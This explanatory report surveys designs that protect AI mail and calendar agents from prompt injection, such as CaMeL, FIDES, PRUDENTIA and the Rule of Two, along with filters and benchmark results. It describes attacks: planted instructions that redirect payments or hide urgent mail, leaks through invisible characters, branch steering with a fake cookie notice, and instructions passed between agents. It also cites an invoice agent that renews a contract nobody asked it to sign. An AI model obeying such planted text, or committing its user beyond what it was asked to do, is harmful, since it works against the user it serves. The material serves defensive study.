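Beurer-Kellner and colleagues worked through ten case studies on paper rather than running a benchmark. One case was an assistant for email and calendars. They expect a fixed plan to make such an assistant only slightly less useful, since its actions should very rarely depend on text from outsiders. The plan does need some flexibility, because a request like "Notify my regular collaborators that I will be on vacation next week" requires emailing people whose number and names aren't known when the plan is made.

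A short list of permitted tools is not enough, because an attacker can misuse tools that look harmless. In another case study, an assistant commits to only finding and moving files, but a planted instruction could still make it search for sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. The planner therefore also has to set any details of each tool call that the user's request supplies, as it did with John Doe's address.

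A later step may need a detail from an email, but reading the email would expose the planner to the attacker. In 2023, Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern to solve this. A privileged model plans and uses tools but never sees untrusted text, which is read by a quarantined model that has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answer in a variable, which the privileged model can refer to only by name. For example, the privileged model can order a message to "the address in variable 1", and the software fills in the address when it makes the call.

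### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), turns the plan into a computer program. As described in *CaMeLoT* (2026), which presents a successor, the planning model receives only the user's request and writes its plan in a restricted version of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. When the program needs information from an email, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model and stores the answer as a variable.

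CaMeL extends the dual LLM pattern mainly by labeling every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter passes the tool's name, the arguments and their labels to a policy, which returns "allow" or "deny".

The labels are needed because a fixed plan doesn't protect the data that passes through it. Suppose the user had asked the assistant to pay this month's invoices instead of adding them up. The plan would rightly include a payment for each invoice, and each payment would need an account number. The stranger's email would supply the stranger's account number, and the money would go there without any change to the plan. If a policy required account numbers to come from the company's supplier records, the label would show that this one came from an email, and the interpreter would refuse the payment.

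CaMeL's guarantee holds only if the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy and someone has written sensible policies. CaMeL isn't designed to prevent attacks that produce only text, such as a misleading summary.

The standard test for these designs is AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in simulated banking, travel, Slack and office environments, with attacks planted in the data. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks under attack with OpenAI's o3, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the attacks CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent.

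Private information can still leak indirectly. If a program visits a web page only when a private answer is "yes", the page's owner can learn the answer from the visit, even though the program sent no private text. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two similar leaks in their own system, one of which relies on an error that the attacker triggers.

Python also makes plans hard to check in advance. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that the types of a Python program's values are known only when it runs, and that errors can change which steps it takes. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events, so that software can verify a plan before running it.

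### FIDES and its labels

FIDES, a Microsoft design described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), uses a planning model that picks one step at a time, as an ordinary agent does, while the surrounding software hides untrusted results from it. FIDES gives each piece of data two labels. The integrity label is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and the confidentiality label is the set of people who may read the data.

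When the system combines two pieces of data, it also joins their labels, an operation written ⊔:

- T ⊔ U = U, so anything derived partly from untrusted data is untrusted.
- {Ana, Ben, Carla} ⊔ {Ben, Carla, David} = {Ben, Carla}, so only people who may read both sources may read the result.

Two rules then govern tool calls. The agent may take a consequential action only if everything that led to it is trusted, and it may send data only to people who are allowed to read it. Costa and colleagues note that the second rule limits what an attacker can get from a hijacking but doesn't stop one by itself.

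With ordinary tracking of this sort, once the agent reads one email from outside, the whole conversation becomes untrusted and the first rule blocks almost everything useful. FIDES avoids this by putting untrusted results into variables, as in the dual LLM pattern. The planner can open a variable if necessary, but the conversation then becomes untrusted. The planner can also have a quarantined model answer a question about the contents in a fixed format. A yes-or-no answer carries a single bit, too little to hold an instruction, so a policy may let the planner read it and continue.

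A user might ask an AI system to read the latest three emails and create a calendar event if one of them proposes a meeting. The quarantined model first answers yes or no as to whether any of them does. If the answer is yes, it extracts the date, time and participants into a variable, and the planner creates the event without seeing those details. The content of the emails determines which of the two outcomes the user described will occur.

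Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy. If the labels are right, an agent that follows the rules won't directly copy private data where outsiders can see it. The proof doesn't cover what someone could infer from the order in which the agent uses its tools. Preventing those inferences would, in effect, mean forbidding any publicly visible action after the agent has read something private.

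### What the checks cost

The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, an older model. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. The security therefore comes from the checks, and hiding text in variables mainly lets the agent get more done while the checks are on. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

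| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average of the four | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

FIDES had a task completion rate about 8 percentage points higher than the ordinary agent with the same checks, and 16 points higher when both ran on OpenAI's o1. The claim in the paper's introduction that FIDES completes more tasks than "a basic planner" refers to this comparison. With GPT-4o, FIDES had a completion rate about 34 points lower than an agent with no checks.

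Some of that loss is deliberate. Many of the banking tasks have the agent read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also what an attacker would want it to do. The researchers found that the right steps depend on the content in 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks, but in only 5% of the office tasks. This fits Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' expectation about email assistants. Real inboxes may fit it less well, because colleagues do send each other requests like "please deal with the attached".

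The rest of the loss came mostly from the model mixing up variable names and making unnecessary calls. Hiding text can also lead to hasty decisions. One banking task was to change the user's password if there was a suspicious transaction. The planner could see the amounts but not the descriptions. It decided that a large payment looked suspicious and changed the password without checking further, which the benchmark counted as a success.

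### Counting approvals as well as tasks

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that such comparisons overstate the drawbacks of the checks. The comparisons let the undefended agent act freely, whereas agents in real use generally stop for approval before consequential actions. A fairer comparison would count the tasks each agent can finish without asking anyone. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent that had to ask before every consequential action finished 24.3% of the AgentDojo tasks on its own, while FIDES, which asks only when a tool call breaks a rule, finished 50.1%.

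The paper's own design, PRUDENTIA, is FIDES with a planner that is given the rules and can search for a plan that follows them. It completed 59.1% of the tasks. With another model, o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed an average of 19.2 approvals for the whole set of tasks, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but it completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

PRUDENTIA can also have the user endorse a piece of content once instead of approving each action that follows from it. If an email lists ten tasks, the user endorses the email and the agent carries out all ten.

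The experiments generously assume that the user approves legitimate actions and stops malicious ones, even though most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment let a clearly dangerous command through. Endorsement also makes each decision matter more. If nine items on the list are genuine and the tenth is hostile, one careless "yes" gives the tenth the same authority as the rest. A person who gets one question may read it more carefully than one who gets ten. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of these prompts, and ways to keep attackers from manipulating them, to later work.

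These designs work much better when a task doesn't depend on the content. In WASP, a test with simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, planted instructions diverted an ordinary agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the site and model. They never diverted PRUDENTIA, which needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent with every model. The user's tasks were to post a comment or upvote a post, which an agent can do without reading what strangers have written on the site.

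### "Do what this email says"

Some requests let the sender of an email decide what the system does. If a user says "do what this email says", a planner that sees only the request can write only a plan as vague as "read the email and follow it", which places no limits on the system's actions. Narisetty and colleagues call tasks in which untrusted text has to drive a consequential action the deepest open problem for these designs. Even "if it's a meeting request, add it to my calendar" is a mild case of this problem.

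Costa and colleagues suggest handling such requests by having the quarantined model pick from a list of actions, such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding an email. The sender can still influence which one the agent chooses but can't add new ones. How much this protects the user depends on which actions are listed. Forwarding an email, for example, is safe only if another rule limits the recipients.

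The assistant can also read the email with its tools switched off, show the user what the email asks for, and treat the user's answer as a new request. The user might reply, "Send her the March figures, but don't change the account details," and the planner can work from that. This adds a step that the user wanted to avoid by saying "do what this email says". For a stranger's email, the extra step seems worthwhile, because the original request gave the sender as much authority as a standing instruction to obey whatever arrives would.

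### False values inside a permitted plan

Even a quite specific request can leave room for an attack. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, the user tells the assistant to answer an email by searching recent mail for whatever the sender wants to know. The plan is to read the email, search the mailbox and send a reply. Without changing these steps, all of which the user asked for, a hostile sender can have the assistant search for something sensitive and hide it in the reply using invisible characters.

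Confidentiality labels can catch this if the reply draws on mail that the sender has no right to read. The same rule would also delay a reply to an honest colleague who asks for a figure from someone else's email, at least until the user approves it. If the quarantined model can return only a number or a date, it can't pass on hidden text, but few people want their replies written that way.

Attackers can also choose among branches that a plan already contains. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner writes the whole program before any model looks at the screen, so it has to anticipate whatever might appear there. Its plans averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches for AgentDojo tasks. The system kept at most 57%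 of the performance that the strongest models reached without the restriction.

Cookie notices are so common on websites that the plans include a branch for closing them. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The model that looks at the screen identified it as a cookie notice, so the program followed that branch, and its click led to a site the attacker controlled. The researchers call this branch steering. They left out CaMeL's data policies because a click at a given point on the screen has no fixed meaning for a rule to check. An email tool is easier to protect because its send command always does the same thing.

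Later work on such agents limits what the planner can learn from the screen. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) describes a design by Nikolić and colleagues that covers untrusted regions of a page with placeholders. A quarantined model can answer questions about those regions with yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a list, but the user must approve any free text. The paper's own design drops the approvals and marks trusted regions instead of untrusted ones. If someone forgets a rule, the system hides too much, which is inconvenient. Narisetty and colleagues warn of the opposite default in FIDES, where data with a forgotten label counts as trusted.

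### When one agent instructs another

Strong deferral can also fail when one agent passes instructions to another, and assistants such as Gemini divide their work among several agents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) tested a system in which each agent had its own CaMeL protection. In one task, the user wanted to send two colleagues feedback on their websites, one of which contained a planted instruction to send someone a malicious link. The coordinating agent copied text from that site into its instructions for the agent that handles Slack. The Slack agent's planner could not detect that some of its instructions came from a web page, so it added the malicious message to its plan.

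Every successful attack on this version worked because content lost its source when an agent rewrote it. A claim in OpenClaw's memory lost its source in a similar way. The researchers saw no successful attacks when they sent instructions and data between agents through separate channels. The fix is to keep the source label attached when an agent rewrites the content.

### When the request can't be trusted

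All of these designs treat the user's request as safe, but sometimes it isn't. A person may paste in text from a hostile web page, or follow a link that contains a forged request, as in SearchLeak. The planner would then plan the steps the attacker wanted.

Context minimization, another of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' patterns, deals with part of this problem. The system uses the request to decide what to look up, then removes the request from the context window before a model writes the answer. In their example, a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and slips in an instruction to offer a large discount. The system turns the message into a database query and deletes the message, so the model that writes the quote receives only the query and the official prices.

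Applied to SearchLeak, this pattern would probably have stopped the attack partway through. Copilot would still have searched for whatever the attacker's link named, but the instruction to put the results into an image address would have been removed before it wrote the answer. A user's legitimate wishes about the answer, such as "in two sentences, for my boss", would also be lost unless the system had saved them separately. The pattern also doesn't protect the model from hostile text in the documents it looks up, so a mail assistant would need both this pattern and a fixed plan.

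### Attackers who know the defense

Benchmark results like CaMeL's come mostly from attacks that existed before the defense did. Narisetty and colleagues think it is therefore too early to be confident in these results. Twelve earlier defenses, which work on the model or try to recognize hostile text, had also done well on fixed tests. When researchers designed attacks specifically against them, most of the defenses failed more than 90% of the time.

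Code that enforces a fixed rule should be harder to attack, because the wording of an attack can't change the rule. The attacker must reach the goal using actions the rule allows. Narisetty and colleagues tested this on Progent, a related defense in which a model writes rules for each tool and ordinary code enforces them. They used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Progent reduced the average success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack tailored to Progent did no better, with a success rate of 2.6%.

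This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the tailored attack disguised the harmful action as a routine step, and the softer wording may simply have been less persuasive. The protection also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about 15 times as many model calls per task.

### What products offer

AI developers' documentation covers when an agent needs approval in more detail than when a model may start reading. Kolluri and colleagues, for instance, describe how GitHub Copilot Chat in the code editor Visual Studio Code runs read-only tools without approval but asks the user before using others. Requiring approval limits what the agent does after reading hostile text, but doesn't delay the reading.

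Users can get close to weak deferral by keeping features such as Apple's notification summaries, Gemini's Daily Brief and OpenClaw's scheduled inbox check switched off. But these settings don't guarantee that no model will read a message before its owner asks, since they don't cover features added in later updates.

Developers can build strong deferral if they want it. Microsoft researchers have published FIDES as open code with a tutorial, and Narisetty and colleagues consider it practical to add some related defenses, such as Progent, to existing agents without rewriting them. CaMeL and FIDES take more work because developers have to replace the agent's planning component.

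### Slower answers and missed alerts

Deferring the reading until the user asks a question makes the user wait longer for an answer. Suppose the quarantined model needs two seconds for each email. Reading the five possible invoices one after another takes ten seconds, on top of the time for planning. Reading them in parallel takes about two, since no email's result depends on another's. A question about a year of mail would be slow either way, and a user who waits too long may prefer the eager assistant.

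In exchange, the assistant never processes messages that nobody asks about. An eager assistant reads every message once. If strong deferral used 2.82 times as many tokens per message, as CaMeL did per task, it would use fewer tokens in total as long as the user's questions required reading less than about 35% of the messages. This estimate is rough because part of CaMeL's overhead goes into planning, and a message that matches several questions gets read several times.

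Neither form of deferral can help with something the user doesn't know to ask about, such as, in Apple's example, the daycare's text about an early pickup. A fixed rule in ordinary code can let through anything from the daycare's number without a model reading it, but it would miss the message if a teacher sent it from a personal phone.

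## Limits on work that must run before a request

Some jobs can't wait for a request, so the designer has to limit them in other ways. Spam and malware filters have to work early because opening a message may be the step that does the harm. Sorting bug reports is useful mainly if it happens before an engineer goes looking for work. A language model could probably tell that a teacher's message to a parent from a personal phone was urgent, but it would have to process the message before the parent asked.

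### What a standing instruction can replace

A user might tell an assistant once, "Sort my incoming mail and alert me to anything urgent." This gives every later run a purpose, which a designer can turn into a short list of permitted results: one of three priority labels, one of six categories, and a phone alert for urgent mail. Ordinary code can reject anything else. An instruction this narrow is about as good as a fresh request for checking the assistant's actions.

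It doesn't narrow down which messages the model reads, though, and nobody is waiting for the result. The agent also has to judge whether an old instruction covers a new situation. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives an example that involves no attacker. An agent that processes invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so its work can continue. The vendor and the amount may be within its limits, but renewal means signing a contract, which nobody asked it to do. An employee would recognize the new commitment and check with someone first.

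OpenAI recommends separate approval for such steps and prefers temporary permissions to permanent ones. An expiry date makes users reconsider permissions they may have forgotten, such as one to answer a supplier during a project that has since ended. It doesn't protect against a hostile email that arrives before the permission expires.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) argues that people who connect their own tools to an agent can stay safe only by never combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. This rule of thumb can help a designer decide which abilities an unattended agent should not combine.

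A mailbox holds private data and accepts messages from anyone who knows the address, so an unattended mail agent can avoid the trifecta only if it has no way to send data out. This is hard to ensure because, according to Willison, any tool that can make a web request, load an image or even show the user a link to click can send data out.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta. Until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, it allows an agent at most two of three properties within a session:

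- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes something or communicates with the outside.

An agent that needs all three properties should not run without human approval or "another reliable means of validation". Property C is broader than Willison's third condition, so the Rule of Two covers an agent that deletes a mailbox on a stranger's orders. The trifecta doesn't cover this case because the agent steals nothing.

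Meta applies the rule to an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot. The designer can remove A (untrusted input) by letting it process mail only from trusted senders, or remove B (access to private data) by running it in a test environment without real data. To restrict C (sending messages), the designer can let it write only to trusted recipients or have a person check each draft.

For an unattended mail sorter, restricting C is the most practical choice, since the sorter has to handle strangers' mail and a real mailbox. Taken literally, however, even applying a label counts as C because it changes something. A designer can get around this by dividing the work between a model that sees only one message and ordinary code that checks the label before applying it. The check arguably protects reliably against everything except a wrong label. Meta concedes that the rule fits background processes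 badly when human approval would be disruptive or ineffective, and it is studying whether other AI agents could supervise these processes.

The rule applies to one session at a time, so it can miss risks carried between sessions. If a session that handles strangers' mail saves a note, and a later session loads that note alongside private data and a sending tool, the later session has all three properties. The heartbeat study showed how a false claim can pass between sessions this way. A designer also has to know everything the agent can reach, including through indirect routes such as the shared cache in Clinejection.

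### What each restriction stops

Starting each background run in a separate session, with an empty context window, keeps a stranger's text from lingering in the conversation where the user later asks for advice. In one scenario from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, a user asks about urgent emails, and a fake marketing email makes the agent mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Using a new session for every message prevents one sender from affecting another's mail this way, because the model sees each message alone. But a separate session doesn't limit what the agent does during the run, and the user still receives whatever the run passes on, such as an alert.

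A model that has no tools and must choose its answers from fixed lists can't forward mail or pass on hidden text. A mail sorter that picks one of three labels and one of six categories has 18 possible answers, or about four bits of information. Adding a free-text field, such as a short reason for the label, would let the sender's words through.

The reader model can still give a wrong answer. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested a defense designed to notice when planted text changes a model's task. Their planted text kept the form of a classification task but redefined its terms, so a model meant to classify sentiment detected spam instead, with over 80% accuracy. Text that redefines "urgent" might mislead a mail sorter in the same way, and the wrong label would pass every format check.

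**Source labels.** Code can attach the sender, date and original message to anything the agent saves, so that the user can see, or a payment rule can check, whether a bank account number came from an email. The label doesn't make the saved information true, and a model may ignore it. *Prompt injection, where each Proton Bridge MCP defence stops* (Considus, 2026), written by the developer of a tool that connects AI assistants to a mailbox, compares such a label to a "no junk mail" sticker.

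The tool therefore also enforces a rule in code. It records where each email address appeared and blocks mail to any address found only in the text of a message or an attachment. This stops a planted instruction to forward invoices to an unfamiliar address. But the rule allows addresses from a message's "From" line, so an attacker could apparently have the data sent to the address the hostile email came from.

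Cutting the agent off from the internet, except for its connection to the model, prevents it from sending private data to an attacker. The block also has to cover images, link previews and files that other software will process, since one of the ReLeak attacks leaked data through a saved file. The block doesn't protect the mailbox, because a hijacked agent can delete or hide messages without contacting anyone.

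**Minimal permissions.** Considus prefers removing a tool to having the assistant refuse to use it, because an attacker can write an email that tries to talk the assistant out of refusing. In Considus's middle setting, the assistant can file, label and draft mail, but it doesn't have the five tools that send it. An attacker can still misuse the remaining tools, for example by having the assistant file a bank's warning where the owner won't look. Permissions can also grow unnoticed. OpenAI warns that an update may let a connection that now only reads data change it too.

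Letting only known senders start a run keeps most strangers' text away from the model. An attacker can still get through by taking over a known sender's account, and a known sender can forward hostile text. The rule also blocks people whom some agents are meant to serve, such as someone reporting a bug for the first time or a teacher messaging from an unfamiliar number.

An agent can prepare a reply or a deletion and hold it until the user approves it, which prevents irreversible harm. The hold has to be outside the model's control. Considus' tool sends mail only if the assistant states that the user has confirmed it, but Considus admits that a hijacked assistant could state this falsely. Saving a draft for the user to send is safer, though users may still approve drafts out of habit. OpenAI adds that the agent may have already read sensitive records by the time the user approves the final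 step, and those records could leak by another route.

### A mail sorter with these restrictions

In a mail sorter that combines these restrictions, each new message starts a fresh session. A model without tools sees only that message and returns a priority label and a category. Code checks that both are on the list and applies them to that message only. It also records that the label came from an automatic run. If the label is "urgent", the code sends a plain-text alert that shows the sender's address. The sorter can connect to nothing on the internet except the model, and it holds any proposed deletion until the user approves it. Anyone can start a run by sending a message, because the teacher's message has to get through, but each address can trigger only a few alerts a day.

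| Attacker's aim | What prevents it | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Forward the mailbox | The model sees one message and has no tools | Nothing through the sorter |
| Hide someone else's message | Code changes only the message just read | Planted text that the other person quotes in their own email |
| Plant a false account number in memory | The sorter saves only labels and categories | The user, or another assistant, may believe the email later |
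| Get a hostile email marked urgent | Nothing | A misleading alert |
| Flood the user with alerts | A daily limit for each address | Alerts from many addresses |

The main remaining attack is therefore to make the assistant assign the wrong priority label. If a fake invoice reaches someone's phone marked as high priority, the person may take the label as the assistant's endorsement and pay it.

Labels can also be wrong without an attacker. Suppose 100 messages arrive each day, two of them urgent, and the model misses 5% of the urgent ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The user then gets about two false alerts and two genuine ones a day, and misses an urgent message about every ten days. The designer can reduce the harm from misses by letting labels trigger alerts but never remove mail from the inbox. A missed message then stays in the inbox, as it would without the sorter, although a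 user who relies on the alerts may check the inbox less often.

### Filters that look for injections

A detection filter can quarantine a hostile email before the sorter's model reads it. But the filter is usually a model too, and it processes a stranger's text before any request. It should therefore have no tools and return only a score or a yes-or-no answer. If an attacker fools it, the hostile email reaches the sorter's model, as it would have without the filter. A false alarm may be worse, because it can delay a genuine urgent message.

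*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) tested filters in a public contest with a simulated email assistant. In two rounds between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 participants submitted 461,640 attack emails, each meant to make the assistant send a message the user hadn't requested. To succeed, an email had to reach the model, get past the defenses and trigger a tool call with the right details. Every run began with a simulated user's request, such as one to summarize the latest emails, so the contest did not test unattended runs.

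The organizers told participants how the defenses worked. One filter was a text classifier from Microsoft. Another, TaskTracker, checks a model's internal activity for signs that its task has changed. The third was an "LLM judge", a language model instructed to flag injections.

The researchers reran the emails that had triggered the tool, and the table shows how many each filter caught. Ranges cover different versions of a filter. The last column gives the average number of failed attempts before a team's first success against each filter in the first round.

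| Filter | Caught, first round | Caught, second round | Failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60–68% | 43–49% | 89 |
| TaskTracker | 76–95% | 90–99.8% | 159 |
| LLM judge | 99.4% | 96.5% | 506 |

These results support using filters, especially several together. Emails that avoided detection were also less likely to trigger the tool. In the first round, 4% of them did, compared with about 19% of flagged emails. No submission in the second round beat all the defenses at once on GPT-4o-mini, the stronger of the two models in the contest.

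A determined attacker can still beat a defense that has a high catch rate on old emails. In the first-round task that required stealing a figure from another email, 32% of the teams that tried eventually got past the judge on GPT-4o-mini. About one team in six beat all the defenses together. The judge raised no false alarms on the harmless test emails, but these were synthetic, and real mail contains many more legitimate instructions. Abdelnabi and colleagues doubt that text classifiers can tell such instructions from attacks that look the same.

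Nasr and colleagues made a stronger case against relying on filters. They attacked the 12 defenses that make Narisetty and colleagues cautious about benchmark results. Four of these defenses were filters. An automated search repeatedly rewrote each attack, using the filter's verdict and confidence score as feedback. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the filters, including Google's Model Armor, and 71% against the fourth, PIGuard. Many of the successful attacks looked like ordinary office messages.

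A stranger sending an email normally doesn't see a filter's confidence score, so these figures show what a well-equipped attacker could achieve rather than what happens in a typical inbox. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

Willison is more skeptical of products that promise to catch "95% of attacks", which he calls a failing grade in web security. Suppose 200 hostile emails each have a 1% chance of hijacking the model. A filter that caught 95% of them at random would reduce the chance of at least one success from 87% to about 10%. That is a large improvement if the model can only label emails, but poor protection if it can make payments. An attacker who can test emails against the filter would also get more than 5% of them through.

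### How well newer models resist

Developers have also trained the models themselves to resist injections, and they now use AI to find attacks. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI model that learned to write injections while other models learned to resist them. The model, GPT-Red, found working attacks against every earlier model in the GPT-5 series and succeeded in more scenarios from the 2025 injection competition than human participants had. OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.6, which did well in a wide range of tests, but Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved".

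Anthropic published results in September 2026 that show how much an attack's measured success rate depends on the attacker. It tested its models on 40 coding scenarios with two versions of Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. The newer version had trained longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic repeated the tests with "probes", filters that inspect the results of tool calls before the model acts on them. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded when the models could reason before answering.

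| Model | Older attacker | Newer attacker | Newer attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% |

The older results alone would have made Opus 5 look hard to hijack. The probes helped, but with 200 attempts per scenario, the newer attacker still succeeded at least once in 35 or more of the 40 scenarios against each of these models. Anthropic considers this test much harsher than real conditions because the attacker had trained on the same scenarios. Real attackers usually don't know their target's setup, and they risk being detected if they keep trying.

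A person's question is hard for an attacker to guess, but this offers less protection when millions of people use the same unattended feature. A mail sorter, for example, gives its model much the same task for every customer. An attacker could probably subscribe to the service and practice on their own mailbox without alerting the victim.

Fable 5.1's results also depended on which model answered. In the newer test, another safety system passed about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which accounted for all the successful attacks. Fable 5.1 answered the other 2,826 requests itself. A company that relies on a model's resistance to attacks therefore needs to test the whole product, including any substitute models. Anthropic has since released a successor (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so these figures no longer describe its newest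 model.

Testing is moving in that direction. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week contest with large prizes for injections against agent software in actual use. It also lists further rounds of the original competition through August 2026.

### What the makers document

Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic document different safeguards that bear on unattended work.

| Maker | Documented safeguard | What can still go wrong |
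|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | On some paid plans, Defender quarantines suspected injection emails before AI tools process them | The filter misses an attack or holds back genuine mail |
| Google | Gmail's AI Inbox leaves out spam, attachments, encrypted mail and anything outside the "Primary" tab | A hostile email reaches the "Primary" tab |
| OpenAI | Scheduled ChatGPT tasks pause before actions that need approval | The user approves carelessly, or the result is misleading |
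| Anthropic | Claude Cowork, an agent product, always runs probes; its "auto mode" also checks proposed actions | An attack gets past the checks |

Google limits what the model reads, and OpenAI limits what the agent does afterward. Microsoft and Anthropic rely on models to recognize attacks, although Anthropic's auto mode also checks actions. In Anthropic's browser test, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 110 scenarios with auto mode on, while 2.6% of attempts succeeded without safeguards. This test was easier than the one with Shade because the attackers had developed their attacks against an older model. The test covered browsing, so it doesn't show how well the checks work in scheduled runs over a mailbox.

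OpenAI's guide for companies covers more of the restrictions than its page on scheduled tasks. The guide recommends that companies running agents isolate and review the agents' memory, limit where data can go, and require independent approval for actions with serious consequences. These recommendations don't describe how ChatGPT's own scheduled tasks work.

The guide also distinguishes controls that enforce a limit, such as code that blocks a destination or caps a payment, from checks that only give advice, such as a model that flags doubtful cases for review. OpenAI advises against relying on a model's judgment alone to prevent an action that must never happen automatically. For an agent that handles mail overnight, this means removing the tool that sends messages or holding every draft until morning, even if a good filter is running.
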